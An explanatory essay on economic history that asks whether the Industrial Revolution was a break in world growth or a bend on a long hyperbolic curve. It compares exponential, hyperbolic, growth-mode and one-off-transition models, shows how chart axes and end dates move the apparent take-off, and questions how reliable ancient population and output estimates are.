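# Was the Industrial Revolution a break in economic growth or a bend on a longer curve?

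## The question and the curves being compared

The Industrial Revolution was the shift to machine production and sustained economic growth that began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. By almost any estimate, the world economy has grown far faster since then than before. Economists and historians disagree about how this fast growth relates to the slow growth before it. Some think growth had been accelerating, with interruptions, since people began farming, and that the acceleration only became obvious in the nineteenth century. Others think something held growth down until about 1800, and that the economy has followed different rules since that constraint disappeared.

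Both camps have respectable evidence. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) plotted world output from 10,000 BCE onwards and found that, on certain axes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like "gentle ripples" on a long climb. In *The Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Gregory Clark (2014) examined efficiency, roughly the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour, capital and land. He found that efficiency growth in successful economies rose from close to zero to close to 1 percent a year, and that in England this seemingly happened within fifty years of 1800. These are different quantities, so world output could easily follow a smooth curve even if efficiency growth rose sharply in one small country.

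### What historians mean by the term

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from 1760 to 1830. Joel Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, traces those dates to T. S. Ashton's 1948 book and credits Arnold Toynbee's 1884 lectures with making the term popular. Other writers extend the period to 1850 or 1860. Clark (2004), in *The British Industrial Revolution, 1760-1860*, writes that in the eighty years or so after 1780, Britain's population nearly tripled, average income more than doubled, farming fell from just under half of national output to just under a fifth, and textile and iron production moved into steam-driven factories. Together, the increases in population and income imply that output grew roughly sixfold, or a little over 2 percent a year.

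Some historians would rather drop the term "Industrial Revolution". According to Mokyr, their main reason is that later research lowered the estimates of British growth in the early decades, which makes "revolution" sound too abrupt. Mokyr keeps the term and argues that no single test could settle the matter, because national income grew gradually while patents and cotton output grew much faster.

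Scholars also disagree about what made the period a revolution. Mokyr sorts them into four schools, which respectively emphasize the spread of competitive markets, the rise of factories and large firms, the growth of aggregates such as national income, and new technology. The shape of an output curve determines whether there was a revolution only for the school that emphasizes aggregates. A historian who emphasizes factories or steam engines could accept a perfectly smooth curve of world output and still call the period a revolution.

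### Output, growth and the Malthusian economy

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts GWP in 2019 at $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. Dividing that by the population of 7.62 billion gives output per person, about $9,660.

The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises per year. GWP in 2018 was $71.6 trillion, so it grew by 2.9 percent in 2019. The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double, and dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good approximation: at 2.9 percent, about 24 years. (The latest doubling actually went faster. GWP was $36.8 trillion in 2000, and doubling it in nineteen years took average growth of about 3.7 percent.)

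Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. If the percentage rate rises over time, growth is superexponential, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Total output and output per person need not move together. Suppose farmers in a region learn to drain their marshes. The harvest grows, and for a while everyone eats better. Fewer children die, the population rises, and each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person falls until births only just match deaths again. The region ends up with more output and more people, but they are about as poor as their grandparents were. Economists call this a Malthusian economy, after Thomas Malthus. In Roodman's series, world output rose by about half between the years 1 and 1000, from $78 billion to $120 billion, but population rose slightly more, so output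 per person fell from $467 to $453.

Brad DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, describes the whole agrarian age up to 1500 this way, with better technology leading to more people rather than better lives. Body height, a rough guide to nutrition, fits that picture. An essay from Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, reports no consistent trend in heights between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age. Some of the flatness in the world series is assumed, though. Nobody has measured incomes in 10,000 BCE, so Roodman enters $400, an estimate of bare subsistence.

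As a result, output per person turns upward later and much more sharply than total output. From 1700 to 1820, total world output grew by about 0.5 percent a year, while output per person grew by less than 0.1 percent. Growth in output per person did not pass 1 percent a year until the period from 1870 to 1913.

### Three meanings of "discontinuity"

Writers who call the Industrial Revolution a discontinuity may mean that the level of output jumped, that its growth rate jumped, or that the process that determines the growth rate changed.

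Nobody in this literature argues that the level of output jumped. Such a jump would mean world output rising from, say, $400 billion one year to $800 billion the next, and in Roodman's series output did not quite double even over the 120 years from 1700 to 1820. Mokyr, who has no doubt that the Industrial Revolution happened, writes that economic change "is rarely dramatic, sudden, or heroic".

Some scholars argue that the growth rate jumped. On this view, output still moves smoothly, but its percentage growth rate rises sharply within a short time. Clark makes this claim about efficiency, and Clark (2024), in *The Industrial Revolution*, adds that the change was complete by 1860, when English efficiency was growing at rates typical of modern England or the United States. Mokyr also treats the increase in the rate of change as the key concept. How short the time must be is partly a matter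 of taste, since fifty years is brief compared with twelve thousand but is most of a lifetime for the people living through it.

To say that the growth process changed is to make a claim about causes. On this view, the rule connecting the current state of the economy to its subsequent growth rate was different after the Industrial Revolution. A lasting change of this kind is called a regime change. Mokyr holds that spells of growth before 1750 ended in retrenchment and stagnation, whereas the technological progress of the Industrial Revolution lasted and put society on a permanently different path.

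Ben Garfinkel leans the same way in the discussion of his essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*. He points out that before industrialization, agriculture made up most of the economy, energy came mainly from plants and muscles, and scientific research played almost no part in growth. A critic replies that a long list of differences counts against a sudden change unless someone can explain why they all changed at once, because growth would have risen smoothly if each had changed at its own pace. Garfinkel answers that one can have good grounds for thinking the changes roughly coincided without knowing why they did. That seems logically right, but historians still have to establish when each change happened.

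Growth can accelerate steeply under a rule that never changes. A snowball rolling down an even slope, for example, picks up snow faster as it gets bigger. So a rise in growth rates, even a large one, does not by itself show that the underlying process changed.

### Four candidate histories

The simplest candidate is a single exponential. If y stands for GWP, then

growth rate of y = s

where s is a constant, and y multiplies by the same factor in every century. Zach Freitas-Groff (2017), in *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution*, makes a tentative case for something close to this. On an ordinary chart any exponential looks flat and then explosive, and where it seems to take off depends on the scale; in his words, "one man's flat line is another man's explosion". He adds that poor measurement could hide slow early growth, while acknowledging that commenters who ran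 the numbers found more evidence for a real change in kind.

An exponential fits world output poorly. One drawn through the first and last points of Roodman's series grows at 0.09 percent a year and puts world output in 1700 at about $55 trillion, compared with $0.4 trillion in the series. That is too high by a factor of about 140, while Roodman's error margin for 1700 is 25 percent either way. The exponential is still useful as a baseline.

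The second candidate is a hyperbola, in which size feeds back into growth:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

The exponent B is the scale effect. If B is zero, the formula reduces to the exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, at which each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. The usual rationale is that a bigger economy has more people to come up with ideas that everyone else can copy. Solving the equation gives

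y = (s × B × (T − t))^(−1/B)

where t is the date and T is a fixed future date at which y becomes infinite. Putting this back into the first formula makes the growth rate equal to 1 / (B × (T − t)), so that it depends only on B and on how many years remain until T. With B at 0.55 and T at 2047, the median date from Roodman's model, growth is 0.5 percent a year in 1700, when 347 years remain, and 6.5 percent in 2019, when 28 remain. Output cannot really become infinite, so anyone who uses the formula has to suppose that it stops applying at some point before T.

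Defenders of the hyperbola disagree on B. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) treats world population as hyperbolic and the surplus each person produces as proportional to population. Total surplus then rises with the square of population, which gives a B of 1/2. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) plots the reciprocal of output, 1/y, and finds a falling straight line, which gives a B of 1.

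*Historical economic growth trends*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, reports that each doubling of the world economy has multiplied the yearly increase in output by about 2.8 to 3.4, where exponential growth would give exactly 2. This implies a B between 0.5 and 0.75, nearer the lower figure. The group's *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends* (2020) takes no considered view, but reports that the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on trend on a "very crude" log-log plot of doubling time against output. Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, argues that the exact value of B matters little, since any value above zero makes growth accelerate and output reach infinity in finite time.

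A third possibility is a sequence of exponentials, which the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, put forward. Hanson calls each period with one typical doubling time a growth mode. In the simplest version the modes just add up:

y = a₁e^(r₁t) + a₂e^(r₂t) + …

Each a is a mode's starting size, and each r is its constant growth rate. The whole economy's growth rate is then an average of the r's, weighted by each mode's share of output. A fast-growing mode can exist for a long time without noticeably affecting the total.

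Hanson's doubling times are 860 years for farming (0.08 percent growth a year) and 15 years for industry (4.7 percent). At these rates, the whole economy grows at only 0.13 percent a year when industry is 1 percent of output, and at 2.4 percent about a century later, when industry reaches half. The actual changeover was slower than this, and to match it Hanson had to add a growth mode with a doubling time of 58 years, for which he had no natural interpretation. He prefers a version that combines two modes x and z as (x^a + z^a)^(1/a), where the power a controls how sharp or gradual the changeover is. This version does not need the extra mode.

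Last comes a one-off transition from a slow regime to a fast one:

growth rate of y = slow rate + (fast rate − slow rate) × w(t)

Here w(t) starts at 0, rises once to 1 and stays there. Economists have built many models that behave roughly like this. In most of those Roodman surveys, including models by Oded Galor and David Weil and by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, people divide their resources between two kinds of production or investment, such as agriculture and manufacturing, and the balance shifts as technology improves. Unlike Hanson's sequence, this history gives no reason to expect another step. It is also the least specific of the four, because w(t) can take almost any shape as it rises, so it is hard to refute with a chart.

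The table compares the four curves with the growth rates in Roodman's series. The exponential runs through the first and last points of that series, the hyperbola has B = 0.55 and T = 2047, and the sequence is Hanson's simple sum.

| History | Before 1700 | 1700 to 1900 | After 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | 0.09% throughout | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| One hyperbola | Rises from 0.015% in 10,000 BCE to 0.5% | Rises from 0.5% to 1.2% | Rises from 2.1% to 6.5% by 2019 |
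| Sequence of exponentials | Near 0.08% for most of the farming era | Climbs past 1.2% | Levels off near 4.7% until a new mode arrives |
| One-off transition | Low, with no lasting rise | One sustained rise | High, with no lasting rise |
| Roodman's series | 0.05% on average; 0.19% from 1500 to 1700 | 0.5% to 1820, 0.8% to 1870, 2.1% to 1913 | 5.0% in the 1960s, 3.1% in the 1980s, 3.6% in the 2010s |

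Every candidate except the single exponential has growth rising between 1700 and 1900, so the disputed centuries are the least useful for telling them apart. The candidates differ more before 1700 and after 1900. The series before 1700 doesn't fit any of them especially well. Growth averages 0.07 percent a year from 5000 BCE to the year 1, drops to 0.04 percent over the next thousand years, then reaches 0.17 percent between 1000 and 1500. These are also the least reliable numbers in the series.

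The data after 1960 are far better, and they count against the hyperbola, under which growth should have tripled by 2019 but instead fell. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, output per person in the world's most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Defenders of the hyperbola also accept a departure from the long curve, but theirs is downward and comes after the Industrial Revolution. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* applies its curve only up to 1973, and *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* describes a diversion to a slower path.

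## How axes and end dates move the apparent bend

Charts of world output usually show a line that runs flat for thousands of years and then climbs almost straight up. The bend, where the line seems to turn upward, depends partly on the economy and partly on the chart's first and last dates, its height and width, and the scale on each axis. Redrawing the chart can remove the bend from some growth curves but not from others.

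### An exponential has no bend of its own

Take an economy that grows at a constant rate r. Somebody draws it on a linear chart, which gives every trillion dollars the same height, and scales the chart so that the value at the final date T just touches the top. At d years before the end, the curve stands at this fraction of its final height:

e^(−rd)

The curve reaches a tenth of its final height d = ln(10)/r years before the chart ends, whatever the end date T. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, that is 115 years at 2 percent growth. The same economy therefore seems to take off around 1785 on a chart that ends in 1900, around 1885 on one that ends in 2000, and around 1985 on one that ends in 2100.

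The apparent bend in an exponential moves with the chart's dates because shifting the curve sideways has the same effect as stretching it vertically: e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs) × e^(rt). If you start and end the chart a century later and shrink the vertical scale to fit, the curve looks the same, but the bend appears a century later.

A tenth of the final height is an arbitrary mark, of course. A more natural candidate for the bend is the point where the curve turns most sharply. Let p be the slope of the line on the paper, in centimetres up per centimetre across. The curvature is then the rate at which p changes, divided by (1 + p²)^(3/2). On an exponential, p changes at a rate proportional to itself, so

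curvature = k × p / (1 + p²)^(3/2)

where k is a constant. This is largest when 1 + p² = 3p², which gives p = 1/√2, or about 0.71. So the sharpest turn comes wherever the line happens to climb at about 35 degrees, and stretching either axis moves that point. On a chart of height H and width W that covers N years, it lies

d = ln(√2 × r × N × H/W) / r

years before the end. For 200 years of 2 percent growth on a square chart, that is 87 years. Making the chart twice as tall moves the turn back to 121 years before the end, and making it twice as wide moves it forward to 52. Each of these changes shifts the turn by one doubling time, about 35 years.

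The start date also matters, because an earlier start puts more years into each centimetre of the horizontal axis. If an economy had grown at a steady 2 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 2019, its curve on a square chart of that period would bend most sharply in about 1728, even though its growth rate never changed.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, relies on this kind of bend in the book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), places information technology near the "knee of the curve", the stage where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and labels the knee on a linear chart. Kurzweil illustrates the idea with a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of the water. Seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they have covered the lake and killed the fish.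 The parable works because the lake has an edge, which makes the last few doublings actually differ from the earlier ones. A chart of world output has no comparable edge, because its top is just the latest figure.

### Hyperbolas and real changes of rate

Hyperbolas behave differently. The simplest, with a scale effect of 1, is

y = C / (tc − t)

where C is a constant and tc is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The curve stands at a tenth of its final height when ten times as many years remain until tc as remain at the end of the chart. Suppose tc is 2027. A chart that ends in 1927 has 100 years remaining at its right-hand edge, so the curve reaches a tenth of its final height with 1,000 years remaining, in 1027. A chart that ends in 2017 has 10 years remaining, and its curve gets there in 1927. The apparent take-off comes 900 years before the edge on one chart and 90 years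 before it on the other, whereas an exponential would keep the distance fixed.

If the scale effect B is below 1, the factor is 10^B instead of 10. With Roodman's values (B = 0.55 and tc = 2047), a chart ending in 1913 seems to take off around 1572, and one ending in 2019 seems to take off around 1948.

So a hyperbola has no built-in bend either. If tc is 2027, a chart from 1027 to 1927 has the same shape as one from 1927 to 2017, because the time left until tc shrinks to a tenth in each. But the hyperbola does have one special date, tc, which an observer can work out from any point on the curve. With B equal to 1, the growth rate is 1/(tc − t), so rates of 1 percent in 1927, 2 percent in 1977 and 10 percent in 2017 all give a tc of 2027.

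Now suppose an economy's growth rate does change, rising from 0.1 percent to 2 percent a year in 1800. On a semi-log chart, which gives equal height to equal multiples, a line's steepness is proportional to the growth rate, so the economy's path is two straight lines that meet at 1800. Stretching the axes changes the angle between the lines, and moving the start or end date changes how far across the page they meet, but they still meet at 1800 in any chart that shows both sides of that date.

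A linear chart can hide the same break and suggest a false one later. If the chart ends in 2019, output in 1800 is only 1.3 percent of the final height, so the corner is too close to the bottom to see. The line seems to take off in 1904, 115 years before the end, exactly where it would if the economy had always grown at 2 percent. If the chart ended in 1850 instead, output in 1800 would be 37 percent of the final height, and the corner would be obvious.

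A hyperbola also curves upward on a semi-log chart, but the position of its sharpest turn depends on the dates the chart covers. On a square chart covering N years, the turn comes N / (√2 × ln(u₀/u₁)) years before tc, where u₀ and u₁ are the years remaining until tc at the chart's start and end. With tc at 2047, a chart from 10,000 BCE to 2019 has its sharpest turn in about 646 CE. If the chart starts in the year 1000 instead, the turn falls in about 1848, and a reader could easily mistake it for the Industrial Revolution.

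A simple check, then, is to draw the semi-log chart from several start dates and see whether the corner stays at the same date. The result is less clear with real data because growth rates take time to change. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* describes the shift from one exponential growth mode to a faster one as a curved join between two straight lines. A chart covering only the join would show continuous acceleration, much like part of a hyperbola.

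A window can also be too short to show any acceleration. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), world population follows a roughly straight line on a semi-log chart from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. Someone with only those seven thousand years of data could reasonably have concluded that growth was exponential. Extending that line to the present gives about 0.2 billion people, a fortieth of the actual number.

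Upward curvature on a semi-log chart does not establish a hyperbola, though. In a paper about feedback loops in AI research, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity at a finite date. Let f(y) be the rate at which y increases. The time y needs to climb from its starting value y₀ to infinity is the sum of the times for all the small steps along the way:

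∫ dy / f(y), from y₀ to infinity

If f(y) is y raised to a power greater than 1, this sum is finite and the curve is a hyperbola. If f(y) is y × log(y), the sum is infinite. Each tenfold increase in y then adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it by the same factor, and y grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially.

The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, so a double exponential on a semi-log chart has the same moving bend that an exponential has on a linear chart. For a window of given length and shape, the bend is always the same distance from the right-hand edge. Roodman notes that Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology produces double exponentials, which can accelerate forever without reaching a singularity, a point where the formula goes to infinity.

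### Roodman's three charts

Roodman's essay on the human trajectory plots one series of gross world product on three sets of axes. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, reaches $741 billion in 1820 and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

Roodman calls the linear chart a hockey stick. The line reaches the upper half of the chart only after 2000. Output in 1820 is 1 percent of the final height, so any earlier acceleration is invisible. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* has a similar chart of world output from 25,000 BCE to the early 1970s, on which the relatively fast growth of the early Iron Age looks almost horizontal. It also includes a chart that stops at 800 BCE, so that modern growth does not set the scale.

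On the semi-log chart, $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are equally spaced. Roodman adds a straight best-fit line for comparison, but the data curve upward and climb steeply at the right. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found strong upward curvature on the same kind of chart for population from the year 0 to 1970 and world output from the year 0 to 2000. So the linear scale alone doesn't explain the steep climb on the hockey stick.

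Roodman's log-log chart also rescales time. It plots years before 2047, with 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 equally spaced. A hyperbola with that end date becomes a straight line. The data lie close to such a line, and the two revolutions appear as what Roodman calls gentle ripples.

The table shows how each chart divides its space at 1820, counting only the part that contains data. The last column gives the line's average steepness after 1820 as a multiple of its average steepness before.

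| Chart | Width after 1820 | Height after 1820 | Steepness after 1820 relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.7% | 99% | About 5,900 times |
| Semi-log | 1.7% | 43% | About 44 times |
| Log-log, counted back from 2047 | 35% | 43% | About 1.4 times |

Switching from a semi-log to a log-log chart does not change the height of any point. The industrial era looks less steep because it is about twenty times as wide on the log-log chart. On that chart, the nineteen years from 2000 to 2019 take up nearly as much width as the five thousand years from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

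On the log-log chart, the slope of the line is the growth rate multiplied by the years remaining until 2047. For a hyperbola, this product is constant at 1/B, or about 1.8 with Roodman's estimate of B. The growth rate therefore has to double each time the remaining years halve to keep the line straight. Between 1820 and 1913, the remaining years fall from 227 to 134, so growth can rise by about 70 percent without producing a bend.

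The ripples around the line are larger than they look. Growth rates in Roodman's series imply slopes of about 0.6 between the years 1 and 1000, 1.4 from 1700 to 1820, 3.2 from 1870 to 1913, 4.1 in the 1960s and 1.2 in the 2010s. The steepest is nearly seven times the shallowest. They look gentle partly because the vertical axis covers more than four and a half factors of ten, so output twice as high as the line predicts would sit above it by only 6 percent of the chart's height. The nineteenth century therefore barely stands out on Roodman's chart, even though he finds in a formal test that its growth was surprisingly fast.

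Some of the straightness also comes from the choice of 2047. That year is the median date from Roodman's fitted model, with a 95 percent range of sixteen years either way, so Roodman used the same data to choose the axis and to draw the plot. The technical paper behind the essay uses 2050 instead, and Roodman gets median dates of 2041 and 2060 from other versions of the sample. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. They probably settled on their end date of November 2026 somewhat informally, and with the date fixed, they could fit a straight line to the logarithms.

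Within Roodman's range of estimates, the choice of reference date changes the chart little. The years after 1820 take up 37 percent of the width with a reference date of 2041 and 31 percent with 2060. A date far outside the range would worsen the fit. Counting back from 2020 would give a quarter of the width to the decade from 2009 to 2019, and the line would flatten at the end. Counting back from 3000 would leave 7 percent of the width for the period since 1820, and the line would curve upward again. The later the reference date, the more closely the log-log chart resembles the semi-log one.

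The log-log chart is therefore a reasonable way to see whether the data are compatible with a hyperbola, but a poor way to look for a break around 1800. A hyperbola's acceleration is already built into the axis, and large departures from the hyperbola look small.

### Is the singularity always near?

The same confusion between a curve and the range over which it is plotted appears in an old argument about technological progress. Kurzweil uses "singularity" for a future period of extremely rapid technological change. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a log-log chart, "Countdown to Singularity", of milestones in biological and technological evolution. Its horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone happened, and its vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the origin of life and cells to fourteen years between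 the personal computer and the World Wide Web, and the points lie close to a straight line.

Part of that pattern follows from how the chart works. Every "next event" has already happened, so the gap after a milestone can't be longer than the time since the milestone. A milestone from a hundred years ago can have a gap of at most a hundred years after it. *The Six Epochs* defends the trend by showing that fifteen lists of key events produce it, but the same limit applies to all fifteen.

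The chart also stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. He asked why, then, the singularity was still forty years away.

Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot. He said the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past, and that a forecast would need a linear time axis. He was partly right, because an axis that counts years before the present has no room for the future, and the present lies infinitely far to the right. But Drum had extended the line only across years that were already over. If inventions were not arriving weekly in 2005, the straight line did not describe those years. Extending a log-log chart into the future can also be valid. If the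 axis counts back from a fixed future date, the line gives definite forecasts up to that date. Roodman's line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which is a meaningful prediction, though it may well prove wrong.

An exponential on a linear chart looks nearly vertical wherever the chart stops, so people at any date can believe that they stand at the take-off. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay that he reposted in 2026. Kelly calls the singularity "a phantom that will materialize anytime you observe exponential acceleration retrospectively". According to him, Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

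An update to the essay adds a set of panels by Philip Winston. In the first, the curve looks vertical thirty years ahead. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, that part looks flatter and a new vertical stretch appears at the right. The same thing happens with further extensions. The last panel uses a logarithmic scale, which removes the effect.

Kelly and Winston are right for exponentials, and the formula e^(−rd) shows why. The growth rate determines how dramatic the panels look. If a quantity doubles every year, as Kurzweil says the power of information technology does, then after ten more years the old endpoint is at about a thousandth of the new height. At 2 percent growth, it is at 82 percent of the new height.

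However, exponential growth is a straight line on a semi-log chart, not on a log-log chart as Kelly writes. Kelly also writes that any log-log graph will show a singularity at the present. Suppose something has grown at 2 percent a year for a thousand years, and plot it on a log-log chart against years before the present. It grew about 66 million-fold between 1,000 and 100 years ago, about sixfold between 100 and 10 years ago, and by 20 percent between 10 years and 1 year ago. These periods have equal widths on the chart, so the line levels off as it approaches the present instead of shooting up.

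A straight line on Kurzweil's chart, by contrast, means that the gap between milestones shrinks in proportion to the time left before a particular date. This pattern is hyperbolic, and under it Franklin's position in 1800 would have differed from ours. On Drum's line, the gap is about a week when about a month remains, or roughly a quarter of the time left. If the gap were always a quarter of the time remaining until 2005, milestones in 1800 would have come about fifty years apart. Franklin's own chart, counting back from 1800, would therefore have flattened at a gap of about fifty years instead of continuing straight towards zero, unless he had included many recent inventions that a modern list would leave out. People compiling such lists may well do this.

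Winston's panels would fail for a hyperbola too. Near the end date, each extension adds more height than the one before, and at tc the curve goes to infinity, so no chart can contain it. Nor is the singularity always near. If tc is 2027, it is a hundred years away for an observer in 1927 and ten years away for an observer in 2017.

The computer scientist Ed Felten writes in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects in a comment that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. Population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01 percent, then to 0.1 percent and then to 1 percent. Exponential growth has a constant rate, so it can't produce such a rise over any period one chooses.

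Evidence about population does not automatically support Kurzweil's chart, however. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports that population followed a hyperbola from the year 1 to 1958, but warns against assuming that the same process produced the pattern in the milestones. In the population data, the number of people grew hyperbolically. If the gap between milestones shrinks in proportion to the time remaining, the rate at which milestones arrive grows hyperbolically, and their total number grows much more slowly.

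Kurzweil mixes hyperbolic and exponential growth. *The Six Epochs* illustrates the word "singularity" with the hyperbola y = 1/x, but mostly describes technology as growing exponentially, with growth rates that stay finite. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) accepts that an exponential looks the same everywhere and says the singularity metaphor does not refer to a point of infinity. He argues instead that growth becomes transformative once it reaches a certain level. When the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The internet's later growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million looked identical on a log scale but changed far more. This is a sensible point about what large networks allow people to do, but the threshold is not a feature of the curve itself.

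Another objection, from a reader of the 2026 repost, was that the argument works for smooth exponentials, but a phase transition is a change in the rules, which can happen while the underlying quantity moves continuously. Kelly, who appears to have written the reply, agreed and admitted to conflating the two ideas. Showing that the Industrial Revolution's bend is an effect of the axes therefore removes one argument for a regime change but does not rule one out.

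### What every window leaves unchanged

The average growth rate over a stated interval is the same on every chart. For output y₁ at date t₁ and y₂ at date t₂, it is

ln(y₂/y₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

In Roodman's series, growth averages 0.05 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1820 and 2.3 percent from 1820 to 2019, which means doubling times of about 1,300 years and 30 years. The ratio of the two rates is the 44 in the table, because steepness on a semi-log chart is proportional to the growth rate. Stretching an axis or choosing a different reference date doesn't change these numbers.

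A badly chosen interval can still mislead. An average growth rate over twelve thousand years hides any changes within that period. The averages before and after 1820 would differ whether the curve was a smooth hyperbola or had a sudden break, so distinguishing the two requires several shorter intervals on both sides of 1800.

Growth rates over shorter intervals are also more sensitive to errors in the output estimates. If output in 10,000 BCE was twice what Roodman assumes, average growth up to 1820 falls only from 0.052 percent a year to 0.046. But an error of 25 percent in the figure for 1700, which is within Roodman's margin, could put growth between 1700 and 1820 anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7 percent a year.

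## Where estimates of ancient output come from

Every figure for world output in the distant past is a reconstruction. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two serious attempts to reconstruct output over the very long run. One is by Angus Maddison, an economic historian who spent decades assembling national figures, and the other is by Brad DeLong (published as De Long). Roodman's series builds on Maddison's and rejects much of DeLong's.

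All three estimates of ancient output multiply population by average income. For Roodman's first data point, in 10,000 BCE, that means 4 million people at $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion. The 4 million is an informed guess, and the $400 is an assumption about bare subsistence.

Nearly all the early growth in this series comes from population growth. By the year 1, output is about 49 times its starting level. Population has grown by a factor of 42, while income per person has risen by only 17 percent. Any trend in ancient economic growth therefore mostly reflects population estimates.

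### Guesses about population

For dates before 10,000 BCE, Roodman uses figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 humans in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Deevey multiplied the area humans lived in by a plausible population density. For 300,000 BCE, he used 85 million square kilometres and 0.012 people per square kilometre.

This method is easy to get wrong. A 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss also multiplied area by density and arrived at half a million people, but Roodman noticed that the paper's figures multiply to 9.65 million. Hanson calls Deevey's numbers "forty year old speculations", but Roodman keeps them because nobody has obviously improved on them.

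The usual source for estimates of world population from 10,000 BCE onwards is the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Other scholars' world totals rarely differ by more than 30 percent for the same date, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because these authors have mostly copied, adjusted or extended one another's figures.

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane examines how the atlas arrived at its numbers. He notes that McEvedy and Jones acknowledged having almost no basis for a German estimate until the late Middle Ages, and none at all for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but printed totals for those periods anyway. For Burma, they cited a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet their figures start in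 400 BCE.

Researchers made some population estimates by starting from a country's first census and working backwards. This can work well if births and deaths are known, as they are for England back to 1541, but few countries have such records. In other cases, researchers assumed that places that seemed similar grew at the same rate. In the resulting estimates, the population of 35 percent of countries grows by an identical percentage between the years 1 and 1000. Round numbers are also suspiciously common. Austria, for example, gains exactly 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800.

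They also tended, especially for dates before 1500, to start from the kind of economy they thought a country had and work out how many people it could feed. This makes their figures a poor guide to economic growth, because an economist who uses a population derived this way to measure the economy just gets their original view of it back.

The estimate of world population for the year 1 has a similar problem. McEvedy and Jones defended a figure 100 million below the one for the year 1000 because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they said everyone agreed best described population growth. The demographers Caldwell and Schindlmayr call this "a dangerous circularity", and I agree.

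A curve drawn through these totals is weak evidence that growth was smooth, because one of the key points was chosen to make the curve smooth.

The economist Michael Kremer used the same atlas for an influential 1993 paper on population and technology. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Garfinkel concludes that, as far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book.

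### Assumptions about income

Maddison estimated world output for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913, and for more recent dates. His population figures before 1500 rely heavily on the atlas. According to Guinnane, Maddison changed only 23 percent of the atlas's country figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500, though some changes were large. For example, he doubled the figure for Peru in the year 1000.

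The income figures also rest on assumptions. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) describes the approach Maddison then preferred for 1500 to 1820, which assumed that income per person was constant in Asia and Africa and grew by 0.1 percent a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe and by 0.2 percent in Western Europe. Over 320 years, the Western European rate raises income per person by about 90 percent. If world income then looks flat before 1820 and steep afterwards, some of the flatness comes from these assumptions.

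Roodman fills the gaps between Maddison's early dates by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This gives the wrong result for the Black Death. Historians think European incomes rose after the plague because fewer people shared the land, but in Roodman's series world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

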